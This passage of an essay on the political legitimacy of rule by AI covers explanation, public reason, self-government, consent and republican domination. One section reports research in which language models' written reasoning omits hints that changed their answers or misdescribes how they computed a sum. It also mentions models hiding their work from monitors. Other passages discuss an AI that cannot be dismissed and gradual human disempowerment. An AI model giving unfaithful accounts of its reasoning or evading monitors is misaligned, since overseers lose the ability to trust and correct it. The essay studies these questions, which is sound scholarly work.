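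In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, the philosopher Lazar argues that a reasonably competent member of the community must be able to determine whether those in power are using that power legitimately and with proper authority. He imagines a town where a computer picks a thousand residents at random to be litter constables and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. One of them orders you to pick up some litter. Because you can't tell whether she is a constable or just a bossy stranger, Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any authority over you. He argues similarly that if you can't tell whether those in power are treating you as an equal, you do not stand in a relation of equality to them, even if their decisions happen to be fair.

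Lazar argues that the powerful owe explanations mainly to the whole political community, because it authorises them, and only partly to the person a decision affects. They therefore do not have to explain every decision to everyone, but they must be able to explain their systems, when asked, at a level a competent citizen can follow. Australia's Robodebt scandal shows what such an explanation can achieve. An automated system sent out thousands of notices demanding that people repay welfare benefits. A class action revealed that it had been averaging people's income, as though someone who worked for half the year had earned the same amount every fortnight. Lazar says the system should not have applied this rule. People could see what was wrong from the rule itself, without reading the code.

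Lazar wants people to be able to learn what rules and evidence a system uses, whether a trivial change in the data would reverse its decision, and who authorised it. A government could supply most of this information even for a system whose inner calculations were very hard to follow, but not for the magical decision box, which applies no rule that anyone can state.

Lazar also argues against the box. Suppose someone bases every decision on a horoscope and, by luck, does very well. She seems less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. Lazar thinks the same is true of a community that relies on "mystical or opaque processes". But the competence assumption rules out luck, and a better comparison might be a patient who takes a drug that has passed every trial although nobody knows how it works. Her choice seems perfectly rational and entirely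 her own. But she knows what she wants the drug to do, and she would be in a very different position if the drug also determined what counted as being well.

*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* argues that a democracy cannot meet the requirement once and for all by passing laws about algorithms for reasons that all citizens could accept. Legislators cannot foresee how a system will develop, it argues, so a breach of anti-discrimination law may come to light only when the operator has to account for that particular system. Having to give an account also makes the operator spell out the system's goals. The first point is contingent, since it would not apply to a machine that never broke the law. The second would apply even to the magical box, because people choose its goals and may have chosen them carelessly.

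### Who can afford to understand

A system can be understandable in principle even if most of the people it governs do not understand it. If a government publishes the full code of the program that assesses housing benefit claims, a landlords' association can hire an analyst to study it, but a tenant with two jobs would need months of training that she has no time for. Most other voters will never claim the benefit, and because one vote makes almost no difference to the rules, they have little reason to learn programming in order to vote well. The people with most at stake are therefore the least able to find out how the system treats them. If legitimacy requires people to actually understand how they are governed, opaque government wrongs the poor more than the rich, and publishing the code alone may increase the advantage of those who can pay to have it read.

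Simpler explanations may help. A counterfactual explanation shows people what would have changed the outcome, for example that the tenant would have qualified if she had earned £40 a week less. She can easily understand this, but she must take somebody's word that it is accurate, and it does not show whether the cutoff is sensible. In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Pamuk judges explanations by how they affect the balance of power between AI experts, officials and the public. She argues that transparency and counterfactual explanations are both meant to empower people but also make them dependent in worrying ways.

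Human governments raise the same problems. Legislatures write tax codes that few taxpayers can read, and people who can afford accountants do better out of them. If a government were legitimate only when every citizen understood its rules, hardly any government in history would have been legitimate. A weaker standard requires only that people could understand the rules with reasonable effort, and the state can reduce that effort by paying for advisers or writing simpler rules. A machine that explained its decisions truthfully and patiently to each tenant, in her own language and for free, might meet this standard better than a housing office does.

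### Whether opacity is itself a wrong

Volkov denies that opacity by itself makes a government illegitimate. In his view, it does so only because it leads rulers to violate the public's rights or their obligations to the public. Algorithms do not seem to have such obligations, so he concludes that Danaher's argument is too simple and that critics of algocracy need new grounds.

The first part of this is quite plausible. Suppose a minister closes a hospital and refuses to say why. We suspect she is doing a favour for a donor, and even if she isn't, she is avoiding questions she has a duty to answer. The harm in her silence seems to come from the suspected favour and the avoided questions. Hardly anyone minds that the timing of traffic lights is obscure, which would be hard to explain if obscurity were always wrong.

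The second part is less convincing. If a patient has a right to know why her hospital closed, she does not obviously lose that right when a machine makes the decision. The machine may have no duty to tell her, but the legislature that put it in charge still has ordinary human duties. Similarly, a hospital that replaced its nurses with machines would still owe its patients proper care. Lazar also places the duty to explain on the people who use computers to exercise power. So a critic can restate the objection as a claim that a legislature wrongs its citizens if it puts a machine in charge that can never answer them.

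This restatement assumes that citizens have a right to reasons, and defending that right takes more than repeating that opacity is bad. If the right exists to expose corruption and mistakes, people need it less when a machine has no interests of its own and an excellent record. But a good record does not weaken the right if it rests on equality, as Danaher and Lazar think. Volkov's argument is therefore most damaging to critics who have never said which of these grounds they rely on.

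### A ruler that states its reasons

Writing in 2016, Danaher was thinking mainly of programs that find patterns in data and return a score. A language model can also give written reasons for a decision, which on the face of it removes the objection. If one decided an appeal about housing benefit, it could set out the facts, cite the regulation and explain why the claim failed, and the tenant could dispute any step.

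*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) makes a common proposal for AI systems whose individual outputs nobody can explain. It suggests that operators publish stable principles for the system and send people short, plain-language letters giving reasons for the decisions that matter most. It also calls for predictable ways to contest outcomes. But the paper is concerned with descriptive legitimacy, which depends on what the public believes. People accept even unwelcome decisions more readily when they receive an explanation they can follow, so a fluent machine might win their acceptance with reasons that had nothing to do with its decision.

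An AI model's written reasoning can leave out something that changed its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic asked two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent.

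In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, examined the inner workings of a language model. When it added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached the correct answer, 95, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. That method is valid, but the model had used a different one.

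These results are limited because the hints were artificial and the models are old by the standards of 2026. A model's answer also probably depends more on its written reasoning when the problem is too hard to solve without writing the steps down. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that models were much less able to hide what they were doing from a monitor on such problems. But that protection weakens as models learn to solve harder problems without writing anything.

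This kind of mismatch may not matter morally. A judge may sense how a case should be decided and only afterwards find the arguments for it. An appeal court examines the arguments in her written judgment rather than how she reached her decision. If the facts and the law support the result, the losing party has received a justification, whatever the psychological cause. By this standard, the model's account of its addition was good enough, since anyone could use it to check that 36 and 59 make 95.

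For a single decision this may be right, but a government makes thousands, and in close cases there are respectable reasons on both sides. A machine that actually decided by claimants' surnames could cite one tenant's savings to justify refusing her, and cite another's rent to justify accepting him, even if both had the same savings. Each decision letter would look sound, and someone would have to compare them to discover the wrong. Reasons that played no part in a decision are also a poor guide to the next one, so people could not plan around them. Lazar therefore wants the powerful to make the right decision for the right reasons.

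Human officials often fail this test as well. In a 2010 review of research on sentencing, Jane Goodman-Delahunty and Siegfried Sporer concluded that the reasons judges give are not a reliable guide to what influenced them. In one study they describe, judges said they had considered many things, including a defendant's ties to the community, but their bail decisions simply followed the prosecutor's recommendation. A machine is easier to check in one respect, because an auditor can change the surname on a claim, run it again and see whether the answer changes. Nobody can do this with a judge who remembers the case. Unfaithful explanations are a serious reason to distrust present systems, but they are not inherent to machines, and people give them too.

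### Reasons that people could not follow

A machine might give its true reasons in full and people might still not understand them. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of legitimacy have always assumed that rulers and the people they rule have roughly similar minds, which he calls cognitive comparability. Rawls needed this assumption because citizens can accept a justification only if they can follow it, and Raz needed it because subjects have to be able to judge an authority's record.

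Rost separates opacity, where people lack the tools to see a system's reasoning, from incomprehensibility, where they could see all of it and still not follow. The risk score COMPAS is opaque because its maker kept the method secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin still allowed judges to consult it, provided they received warnings about its limits. People could have understood the method if the company had published it, since COMPAS is a fairly simple statistical model. A two-hundred-page judicial opinion is also hard to read, but a diligent reader can follow it. Rost thinks that a machine far more capable than any human institution would be incomprehensible, because its advantage would come from thinking that people cannot do. If we made it reason only in ways we could follow, it would lose the advantage for which we had appointed it.

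That last step does not always follow, because finding an answer and justifying it are different tasks. Few people could say offhand which two whole numbers above 1 multiply to make 8,051, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 83 and 97 do. Some public decisions are similar. A machine might search through more bus timetables than any planner could, then publish one that passengers can see is better than the old one. The difficulty remains for other decisions. If a machine raised interest rates to prevent a recession eight years later, and its forecast depended on thousands of interacting causes, a short summary would not let anyone judge whether the decision was right.

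For decisions like that, people would have to rely on results, and Rost argues that this becomes harder as the gap in ability grows. A very powerful ruler changes the world so much that nobody can tell how things would have gone without it. It may also be the only one able to tell whether the measures of its success still reflect what people care about. Suppose it runs the schools and test scores rise every year. Parents might have only the machine to ask whether children were learning more or the tests had stopped measuring what mattered.

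The usual checks on officials would also stop making up for one another's weaknesses under a ruler far beyond its overseers' understanding. A central bank may explain its reasoning badly, but legislators can still question the governor and replace her if inflation gets out of hand. Rost points out that each of these checks depends on the overseers' ability to judge performance for themselves. All of them would therefore weaken together under such a ruler.

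Rost considers the objection that his result is circular, since he tests a superhuman machine by standards that assume human rulers. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, so they are not designed to produce failure. He also accepts that the fault may lie partly in the standards, and he calls for new theory to explain what justification could mean between such unequal minds. An instrumentalist would take this as a reason to drop public reason and judge by results as best we can. A defender of public reason can answer that we do not usually abolish a condition of office because a candidate cannot meet it. Parents make decisions for small children on grounds the children cannot follow, and we don't think this wrongs them. But children lack the standing of adult citizens, and they grow up, whereas the citizens Rost describes would never be able to follow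 the machine's reasons.

In the meantime, he suggests that a workable proposal would probably have to limit such a machine to areas where people can assess the outcomes. Like Raz's test, this limit would often let the machine manage an epidemic. It would not let the machine decide how much people today should give up for people born in two hundred years, since nobody now alive will see the results.

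## Self-government: participation, consent and the power to take a delegation back

If a city's AI explained every decision clearly enough for anyone to follow, the residents would understand their laws but would still not have made them. People who think this matters may be making any of three claims: that taking part in politics is good for people, that a people has a right to make its own laws, or that every citizen is entitled to an equal say. A government that held lively public debates and then ignored them might do its citizens good without letting them make the laws. So each claim needs to be tested separately against the case of a machine that decides better than people do.

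### Whether people need politics

Aristotle held that human beings are political animals, who fully realise their nature only by governing themselves together. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill gave this idea a form that closely fits rule by AI. He examines the old saying that a good despot would be the best ruler. Such a despot would have to supervise every branch of the administration, and Mill thinks this labour so great that a good man would hardly accept it except to escape some intolerable evil. Even if this difficulty were overcome, he argues, the country would have one man of superhuman mental energy "managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people".

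Mill is in effect making the competence assumption. He sets aside the burden that governing would place on a despot, so his objection would still apply to a machine that did not find the work a burden. He thought few people think hard about a question when their conclusions will change nothing, so citizens under a good despot would stop learning about public affairs. They would also lose the moral training that jurors get from having to weigh interests other than their own.

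Sætra replies that Aristotle also ranked the philosopher's life above the statesman's, so some scholars read Aristotle as recommending only reluctant participation. He adds that a hedonist might gladly exchange political activity for wealth and leisure. He also points out that most people do little in politics now, and that an argument that everyone must participate fully would count against representative government too. Sætra expects his technocracy to leave people plenty to do. He thinks they would find debates about basic values easier to join than disputes about policy, and that they could help design the algorithms.

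The point that people participate little today works better against Aristotle than against Mill. Someone who votes once every four years does very little, but the newspapers she reads and the campaigns that ask for her support exist partly because votes have consequences. Sætra also concedes that a debate confined to basic values might not satisfy someone who believes people need full participation.

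A larger difficulty for Mill is that his objection concerns results. If rule by AI made people passive, that would be a bad outcome, and an instrumentalist could weigh it against lives saved or poverty reduced. A machine that could reliably identify what was good for people would also detect the problem. It might hand back decisions about schools and parks, even if it predicted that people would decide slightly less well. Mill could answer that people would soon recognise these decisions as exercises and lose interest. Even so, his argument supports leaving people some real decisions more than it supports keeping AI out of all the others. How many they would need is an empirical question, and nobody has yet lived under such a government.

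Rulers can also use arguments from improvement to justify their power. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill himself defended despotism over peoples he called barbarians, provided that it aimed to improve them and succeeded. If the only reason to let people govern themselves is that it develops their abilities, a ruler can always say that they are not ready yet, or that some other activity would develop them faster. A right to self-government would not depend on either claim.

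### Being the author of the law

*Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (Slater, 2025) approaches that right through lottocracy, a proposal by the philosopher Alexander Guerrero that does not involve machines. Guerrero argues that rich interests can capture elected politicians because voters cannot stay informed about everything a government does. He would have assemblies chosen by lot make the laws, each on one subject such as agriculture or tax. An assembly would have about 300 members serving three-year terms, with a hundred replaced every year, and it could call experts to advise it. Bribing a member would achieve little, since she would have a small influence over one subject for a short time. Guerrero thinks lottocracy might follow public opinion more closely than elected parliaments do, and govern better. Lachlan Umbers replies that the rich could try to influence the experts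 instead.

Slater grants Guerrero's claims for the sake of argument but points out that a good enough AI might do even better on both counts. He imagines one called Landru, after a computer in *Star Trek*, which designs policy from surveys and social media. Its proposals are so good that politicians begin to adopt them unchanged. Eventually one politician departs from its advice and things go badly. The outraged public votes in a referendum to hand all policy to Landru.

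Slater thinks the laws lack authorisation even if they are good and match what people want. An assistant who orders new office furniture without asking wrongs her employer, even if the employer would have ordered the same furniture the next day. Slater draws on the philosopher Ben Colburn, for whom autonomous people decide what is valuable and are responsible for the shape their lives take. It is not enough that their lives happen to take the shape they would have chosen. Slater applies this idea to societies as well as individuals. A pure lottocracy also fails this standard, since 300 citizens make the law for everyone else. The political theorist Cristina Lafont similarly calls it a "rule of the minority".

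Replacing voting with data would repeat the assistant's mistake. Lechterman discusses the writer Jamie Susskind's idea of "data democracy", in which a government would use citizens' purchases, journeys and searches to learn what they want. Lechterman objects that people's online habits may reveal their vices better than their values. A more accurate system would meet his objection but not Slater's, because predicting what someone would choose is different from letting her choose it.

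The weak point in Slater's argument is the step from one employer to a nation. A woman who voted against a fuel tax and has to pay it anyway is hardly its author, and her vote made almost no difference to the result. If only the people as a whole is the author, it is hard to say who is wronged when the people stops being the author. Slater acknowledges that philosophers dispute whether groups can be agents, and he assumes that group autonomy works much like personal autonomy.

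Lechterman reports a version that doesn't need this assumption. Some philosophers argue that people under rule by AI would reasonably feel alienated from their society, because nothing in it would come from their own agency. Even the woman who lost the vote on fuel tax can see the law as something that she and her neighbours argued over and could change. Lechterman finds it unclear how much weight the interest in avoiding this alienation has, and expects that many people would trade it for a dramatic reduction in injustice. It therefore looks like a pro tanto reason against rule by AI, one that other reasons can outweigh. It probably matters more for a law on abortion or conscription, which affects people's idea of what sort of country they live in, than for a bus timetable, which hardly anyone wants to help write.

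Sætra's reply partly misses these objections. He considers the claim that people will not *regard* a government as legitimate unless they take part in it. A popular AI government would prove that prediction wrong, but it would not show that people had no right to make their own laws. His other replies do address that right. He notes that for Thomas Hobbes, a government gets its legitimacy from a social contract that gives everyone security, whoever then rules. He also notes that unelected officials already make many of the rules we live under, so he thinks the move to an AI technocracy might be less radical than it looks.

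The comparison with officials is fair, but it omits that a legislature can overrule a ministry, rewrite its powers or abolish it, and that voters can replace the legislature. A citizen who dislikes a food-safety rule can therefore trace it to people she and other voters elected. Whether she could do the same with an AI's rules would depend on how the AI got its power and who could take it away.

### An equal say

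The philosopher Thomas Christiano bases his defence of democracy on the equality of persons. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), he starts from the fact that citizens disagree about justice and that everyone's judgment is fallible and tends to favour their own interests. In these conditions, a government must treat people as equals in a way they can see, and Christiano argues that only an equal say in the matters they disagree about can show them this. In his view, people with no say will find that others misjudge their needs, that the world they live in reflects other people's ideas, and that society does not take their judgment seriously.

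The competence assumption weakens the first of these complaints most. Councillors who can hear may forget that deaf passengers need written announcements, and a deaf voter can remind them. An AI that governed better than any council would presumably already know this, though perhaps only because it had asked deaf people. The complaint about not feeling at home in the world is much the same as the one about alienation, and it still holds even if the AI is competent.

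The complaint about judgment is harder to assess. Denying women the vote implied that their judgment counted for less than men's. But rule by AI ranks no citizen above another. Citizens are as equal under Landru, where none has any chance of power, as they are in a lottocracy, where all have the same chance. Lechterman therefore doubts that arguments from social equality can defeat the case for rule by a sufficiently good machine. If the claim to an equal say is purely comparative, a society could satisfy it by giving nobody a say.

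A follower of Christiano can answer that people's claim is to an equal share of something they are owed, just as taking the right to a fair trial away from everyone would not respect anyone's right to one. This seems correct, but it makes equality depend on a prior claim to have some say. So the objection to rule by AI rests more on that prior claim than on equality between citizens. (Whether people would be inferior to the machine itself is a matter of domination and social rank.)

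In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) combines the arguments from equality and authorship. He uses "automatic authorities" for computer systems that exercise power over people by shaping what they can know, what they can have and which options are open to them. He argues that power over others always faces objections from individual freedom, social equality and collective self-determination, even when it does good. Good results might outweigh these objections, but answering them fully also requires that the right people hold the power and use it in the right way.

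Lazar's account of social equality suggests a reply to Sætra's remark that most people are inactive. On this account, citizens are equals if they have an equal *opportunity* to shape the shared terms of their lives, even if they don't use it. Someone who has never voted can still decide to vote next time, but under rule by AI she could not. Collective self-determination is more demanding, because enough people must actually take part in shaping their society according to their values.

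Lazar illustrates the problem using the smartphone apps that warned people of contact with Covid-19. The apps worked properly only with Apple and Google's Bluetooth system. The companies chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but could not help health officials trace contacts. Lazar leaves open whether they struck the right balance. He objects that public health authorities in democracies should have made the choice, and this objection would stand even if Apple and Google had consulted an infallible computer.

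At the end of the chapter, he thinks it "extremely unlikely" that an AI system governing by itself could be consistent with collective self-determination. He also questions whether a society that handed over important parts of its self-government to computer models would be a society of equals. He concludes that researchers should aim to prevent the deployment of all-powerful AI systems instead of trying to make them reliably benevolent.

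Lazar presents his doubt about self-determination as a first impression, and a defender of rule by AI can reply using his own account of authority. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) argues that authority comes from the community subject to the power, which confers it through democratic procedures. He thinks the Oversight Board that reviews Facebook's decisions about what users may post lacks authority, even if its rulings are sound and its procedures impeccable, because the company created it unilaterally. But if the Board lacks only a democratic mandate, a community could presumably give one to a machine.

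### Whether a vote could authorise rule by AI

Consent is the obvious way to give someone power over you. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that consent must be informed and voluntary, and that people rarely give such consent to automated decisions. A defendant cannot move her case to another court to avoid a risk score. Poorer people have fewer alternatives, so they are more likely to face systems they never agreed to.

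A democratic vote does not require everyone's agreement. In the version of their paper published in 2025, Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that democratic authorisation is "more promising and broadly applicable" than consent or public reason as a way to legitimate automated decisions. They think power is objectionable because some people get to decide for others. If everyone has equal influence over who holds power and what its limits are, nobody is subordinate to anybody else, even when people disagree deeply about the outcome.

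Voters would not have to settle technical questions. Stone and Mittelstadt draw a comparison with insurance. Legislators and regulators decide who may sell insurance, how much capital an insurer must hold and which kinds of discrimination to forbid, and insurers set each customer's premium. A legislature could authorise an automated system for assessing benefit claims in the same way. Real elections never give everyone equal influence, so Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as a matter of degree and think even an imperfect authorisation confers some.

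Their argument concerns people who exercise power *through* automated systems, and it doesn't extend easily to a machine that replaces the legislature. The insurers' authority is acceptable partly because parliament can still change the rules. If parliament gave insurers the power to write insurance law and then dissolved itself, the original vote would do much less to justify that power to a customer who complained ten years later.

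*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) proposes that the public write the principles on which AI systems act. Anthropic trains its models to follow a written "constitution", but Abiri objects that a private company has no standing to make such political choices for everyone. He would have citizens draft the document through public hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations, and would require developers to train every frontier model used in the country on it. Even principles written by the public need interpretation. Lazar describes Anthropic's first constitution as full of ambiguities and conflicts, and observes that the model did most of the interpreting. Countries with human judges have a similar problem, but they can amend the text or appoint different judges.

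Slater's solution keeps the public closer to each decision. He would have an assembly chosen by lot draft a law and explain it, and then let everyone vote on it. Ireland did something similar when a citizens' assembly helped set the question for its referendum on abortion. An AI could do the assembly's job if it could give reasons that at least some people could understand and explain to the rest. This seems to meet the objection from authorship, but it does so by giving up rule by AI, because an AI whose proposals become law only when the people approve them is an adviser.

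### What surveys of public support can show

In a 2021 IE University survey, a small majority of Europeans favoured replacing some politicians with AI, but this does not show that many people would authorise rule by AI if asked. The researchers asked 2,769 people in eleven countries how they would feel about reducing the number of members of their national parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Supporting this is different from supporting rule by AI, because human members would have kept the other seats. The survey is also now mainly of historical interest, because few people had ever had a conversation with a capable AI before ChatGPT was released in 2022.

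Even unanimous support in a new survey would not authorise an AI to govern. If you tell a friend that your neighbour would look after your garden well, you have not given the neighbour permission to come in. Authorisation is an act, usually carried out through a procedure that lets opponents argue back and makes clear what people are agreeing to. Stone and Mittelstadt add two reasons to distrust favourable opinions about automated systems in particular. People become reluctant to question institutions that are part of their daily lives, and computers seem objective, though they may not be. Support could therefore be highest in a country that had depended on its AI for so long that nobody could imagine doing without it.

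An experiment that Engel describes gives some evidence about why people want a say. Participants earned money from a tedious task and were supposed to pay 30 per cent of it in tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. A random draw chose the recipient unless participants paid for some influence over the choice. They paid more when they could get more influence, and they also paid their tax more honestly. Engel and his colleagues concluded that people mainly wanted influence to get a result they liked, rather than out of a desire to take part. They reached this view because most participants believed, correctly, that the others would choose organisations they themselves found acceptable.

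This evidence supports instrumentalists, though a laboratory experiment in which students choose a charity may not show much about how citizens would feel about losing the vote. Members of an unpopular religious minority, who can't expect others to choose as they would, might value a say for other reasons. People can also have a right to something they want only for its results, as most of us do with money.

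### Giving power away for good

Slater imagines a country that votes every fifty years on whether to keep Landru. A woman who turned eighteen a year after one vote would be sixty-seven before she could vote on the question. He argues that a society is autonomous only if it makes important decisions repeatedly over a long period, so an occasional vote is not enough. A referendum that handed over power for ever would be the extreme case. Slater does not say how often people should vote.

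Mill discussed the equivalent choice for a single person in *On Liberty*. He generally lets adults take risks, so someone about to cross a dangerous bridge should be warned but allowed to cross. Yet he thinks the law should not enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery. He reasons that we let people make their own choices out of respect for their liberty, and a man who sells himself gives up all future use of it in a single act. Mill concludes that the principle of freedom cannot require that a person be free to give up his freedom.

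The argument doesn't depend on a cruel master, so it also applies to a benevolent machine. A referendum has authority because a people is entitled to govern itself. If a people voted to give up self-government permanently, it would be relying on the same entitlement it was denying to every later electorate. In one respect this would be worse than selling oneself, because most of the people the vote bound would not yet have been born.

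Constitutions also bind later generations, some permanently. Germany's Basic Law forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy. But this rule removes one option so that later voters keep the others, whereas permanently giving power to an AI would remove nearly all their options.

A better argument for making a delegation hard to reverse is that voters who could dismiss an AI at any moment might do so just after it had raised a tax that was unpopular but necessary. Governments make central banks independent partly for a similar reason, since politicians would otherwise be tempted to cut interest rates before an election. But this only justifies slowing a dismissal down. If voters had to confirm a dismissal in a second referendum two years later, the AI would have time to be proved right, and they could still remove it.

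An instrumentalist may reply that if the machine governs better, taking power back would only do harm. But that would justify a permanent grant of power only if the machine always governed better, even in circumstances nobody can foresee. Sætra notes that Covid-19 disrupted many machine-learning models because developers had trained them on normal behaviour. He would let people step in when the AI failed or when they simply wished to use it less. They could take back power without proving that the machine had made a mistake, just as an employer can stop delegating to an assistant who has done nothing wrong.

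If people can only vote to keep the AI or dismiss it, they have less control than in an ordinary election, where they can choose between programmes. Several AI systems with different programmes could compete for office instead. Lechterman mentions two early attempts, a chatbot called Alisa that challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2018 and another called SAM in New Zealand. Neither won. A machine that had to win regular elections against human and artificial rivals would meet most of the conditions that Stone and Mittelstadt set for human representatives, so the objection from self-government would have little force against it. Anyone who still thought it should not hold office would need another reason why a machine is unfit to represent people.

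A legal right to dismiss the AI would be of little use, however, if people could not govern without it. If no human official had run the tax system for forty years, dismissing the AI might leave pensions unpaid. Voters would then renew its mandate whatever they thought of it, and by Stone and Mittelstadt's test of consent their choice would not be voluntary, because they would have no reasonable alternative.

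Human rulers need clerks and soldiers, so people have also resisted them by refusing to cooperate. Lazar imagines a virtual society called Pre-Emptopolis, in which software makes forbidden acts impossible, so nobody can disobey. If an AI governed that way and ignored a vote, people would have no way to enforce the result. To be able to take power back, a society would have to train people to govern, let them practise on real decisions, and keep the vote count out of the AI's control. Under the competence assumption, it would also have to accept that people would make some of those decisions worse than the AI would have.

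### Losing influence without deciding to

A society might never hold the referendum if machines came to power through what Sætra calls AI creep. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues explain how people could lose their influence even if no AI tried to seize power. They argue that governments and economies serve people partly because they need them. States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, which gives rulers a reason to keep them reasonably content. If AI did most of this work, that reason would weaken. Elections might continue, but governments would have less to fear from ignoring voters. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could become irreversible.

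This forecast rests on reasoning about incentives, and it could be wrong because laws and habits sometimes protect people on whom the state does not depend, such as the very old. But the mechanism does not require the AI to make bad decisions. A ministry might use AI first to forecast demand for hospital beds, then to draft its budget and finally to set it, and each change might improve the service. An instrumentalist judging each change separately would approve them all. Together, the changes could still transfer power in a way that voters would have refused if asked and could no longer reverse.

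Nobody could defend such a transfer by saying the people had agreed to it. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that whenever automation gives power to someone new, or substantially changes the power of those who already hold it, the new relationship needs its own legitimation. A legislature could apply this to the hospital budget by voting separately on each step and making every grant of power expire after a few years. Power would then return to people unless the legislators decided to renew the grant.

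## Domination and social rank: whether a machine ruler makes people unfree or inferior

Suppose a society can no longer dismiss the AI that governs it, but the AI continues to govern well. Nobody goes to prison unjustly and everyone receives the benefits they qualify for, so people might never notice the change. One tradition in political philosophy holds that they would still be unfree, because they would depend on the machine's goodwill. A newer theory objects to power because it places some people above others. Two philosophers have used these theories to argue that machines should take over much of the work of government, even though both theories seem to condemn rule by AI.

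### The kindly master

The older tradition is republicanism, a view of freedom that goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to any political party. Its standard example is a slave whose kind master has a legal right to whip him at any time but mostly leaves him alone. If people are free as long as nobody interferes with them, this slave has a good deal of freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some people find this conclusion deeply counterintuitive. Republicans call the slave unfree because he can do what he wants only while his master allows it.

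The philosopher Philip Pettit (2026) sets out three conditions for domination in *Domination and Subordination*. First, there must be an agent, such as a person or an organised group. A flood can ruin your plans, but it can't dominate you. Second, the agent must be able to interfere deliberately in your choices, by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or deceiving you about it. Third, the agent must be able to do this more or less at will, without anyone controlling how it uses this power. In Pettit's example, an employer could sack a worker for what she says about the government. He lets her say what she likes at election time, but he still dominates her because she needs his permission.

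Nobody can be secure against every slight, so Pettit asks for security only in the basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and managing one's own affairs. People have enough security if they pass his "eyeball test", which means they can look one another in the eye without the other's power to interfere giving them good reason for fear or deference. A worker who laughs at her employer's jokes because he could sack her fails the test.

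A state can also dominate people, since it makes laws and punishes those who break them. Pettit thinks citizens can prevent this by controlling the state together, through a constitution, elections and the right to contest its decisions in the courts, in the media or on the streets. Some decisions will still go against them, such as one to build a prison near their homes. The controls are good enough if those citizens have reason to think this was just tough luck, and not due to officials' hostility or indifference towards them.

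A machine that nobody could contest or remove would be much like the kindly master. Assuming that it rules competently doesn't answer the objection, because the slaves' complaint was not about how well the master used his power.

### Standing below another person

Niko Kolodny thinks republicans have misdescribed what is wrong with having a master. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that people have a claim against standing below another person in a social hierarchy. As Sharp (2023) explains in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, these hierarchies consist of differences in power, authority and regard (Kolodny's term for favourable treatment such as respect and courtesy). The worst hierarchies are slavery and caste, but many differences in rank are harmless because of what he calls tempering factors. For example, a swimming teacher can order you out of the pool, but her power covers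 very little, and you can escape it by going home.

Nobody can easily escape the state, and Kolodny points out that the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". The power of a tax inspector over a shopkeeper is therefore one human being's power over another. Kolodny thinks that to temper this power, officials should have no more discretion than the purpose of their office requires, and everyone subject to them should have an equal opportunity to influence what they do.

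Kolodny argues that without the claim against inferiority we could not fully explain why corruption or discrimination is wrong, and he doesn't derive the claim from anything more basic. Sharp finds this argument powerful but inconclusive, because it leaves unclear what interest the claim protects. If hierarchy is bad only because it damages people's self-respect or restricts their freedom, an instrumentalist can weigh those harms against the good a ruler does.

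The two theories can lead to different conclusions about the same relationship. In Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit argues that on Kolodny's account Torvald's goodwill could end her subordination, but on his own account she remains dominated until the law changes. For Pettit, then, a modest and courteous machine would be no improvement on an arrogant one with the same powers.

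Rule by AI may be compatible with Kolodny's principle, because he objects to people being inferior to other *people*. It seems at first to violate that principle as badly as it violates Pettit's, since a machine with final authority over everyone would be at the top of a very steep hierarchy.

### Why replacing officials might make people freer

Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that anyone who accepts either theory has strong reasons to welcome machines into government. They use "rule by automation" to mean any system that replaces human discretion in administering, enforcing or adjudicating the law. This is narrower than rule by AI, because people would still make the laws.

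The argument starts from the rule of law. Republicans want a government of laws and not of men because laws control what officials can do. But someone has to decide whether a law applies to a case and what it requires, and to that extent people still depend on an official's will.

Sparks and Jayaram's main example is a police search. In the United States, an officer may stop and frisk someone on "reasonable suspicion". Suppose an officer stops a man walking home at night. Elected legislators may have approved the standard, and the man may be able to complain afterwards. But the standard is vague and the authorities often defer to the officer's judgment, so whether the man is frisked depends largely on what one officer thinks of him. This gives him good reason to be very polite. When the Supreme Court allowed such searches in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), Justice William Douglas objected that police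 could now pick a man up "whenever they do not like the cut of his jib".

Pettit accepts official discretion if people can contest decisions and have abuses punished, have good grounds to trust the officials, and share equal influence over laws that rest on reasons everyone can accept. Under these conditions, he would call an unwelcome search tough luck. Sparks and Jayaram reply that the person searched is still subject to the officer's will, which republicans object to whether that will is good or bad. They also doubt that the conditions often hold, especially the one about trust. Pettit might say that someone has to exercise discretion, since without effective policing people would dominate one another. Sparks and Jayaram answer that a machine could do that work instead.

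Suppose police may search a man only if a program confirms two grounds set by the legislature, for example that a burglar alarm has gone off nearby in the last ten minutes and that he fits a witness's description. On Sparks and Jayaram's account, this makes him freer in three ways. The program is not an agent, so it cannot dominate him. It applies the same rule to everyone, so he can know in advance what would get him searched. And it has no moods, so he gains nothing by grovelling.

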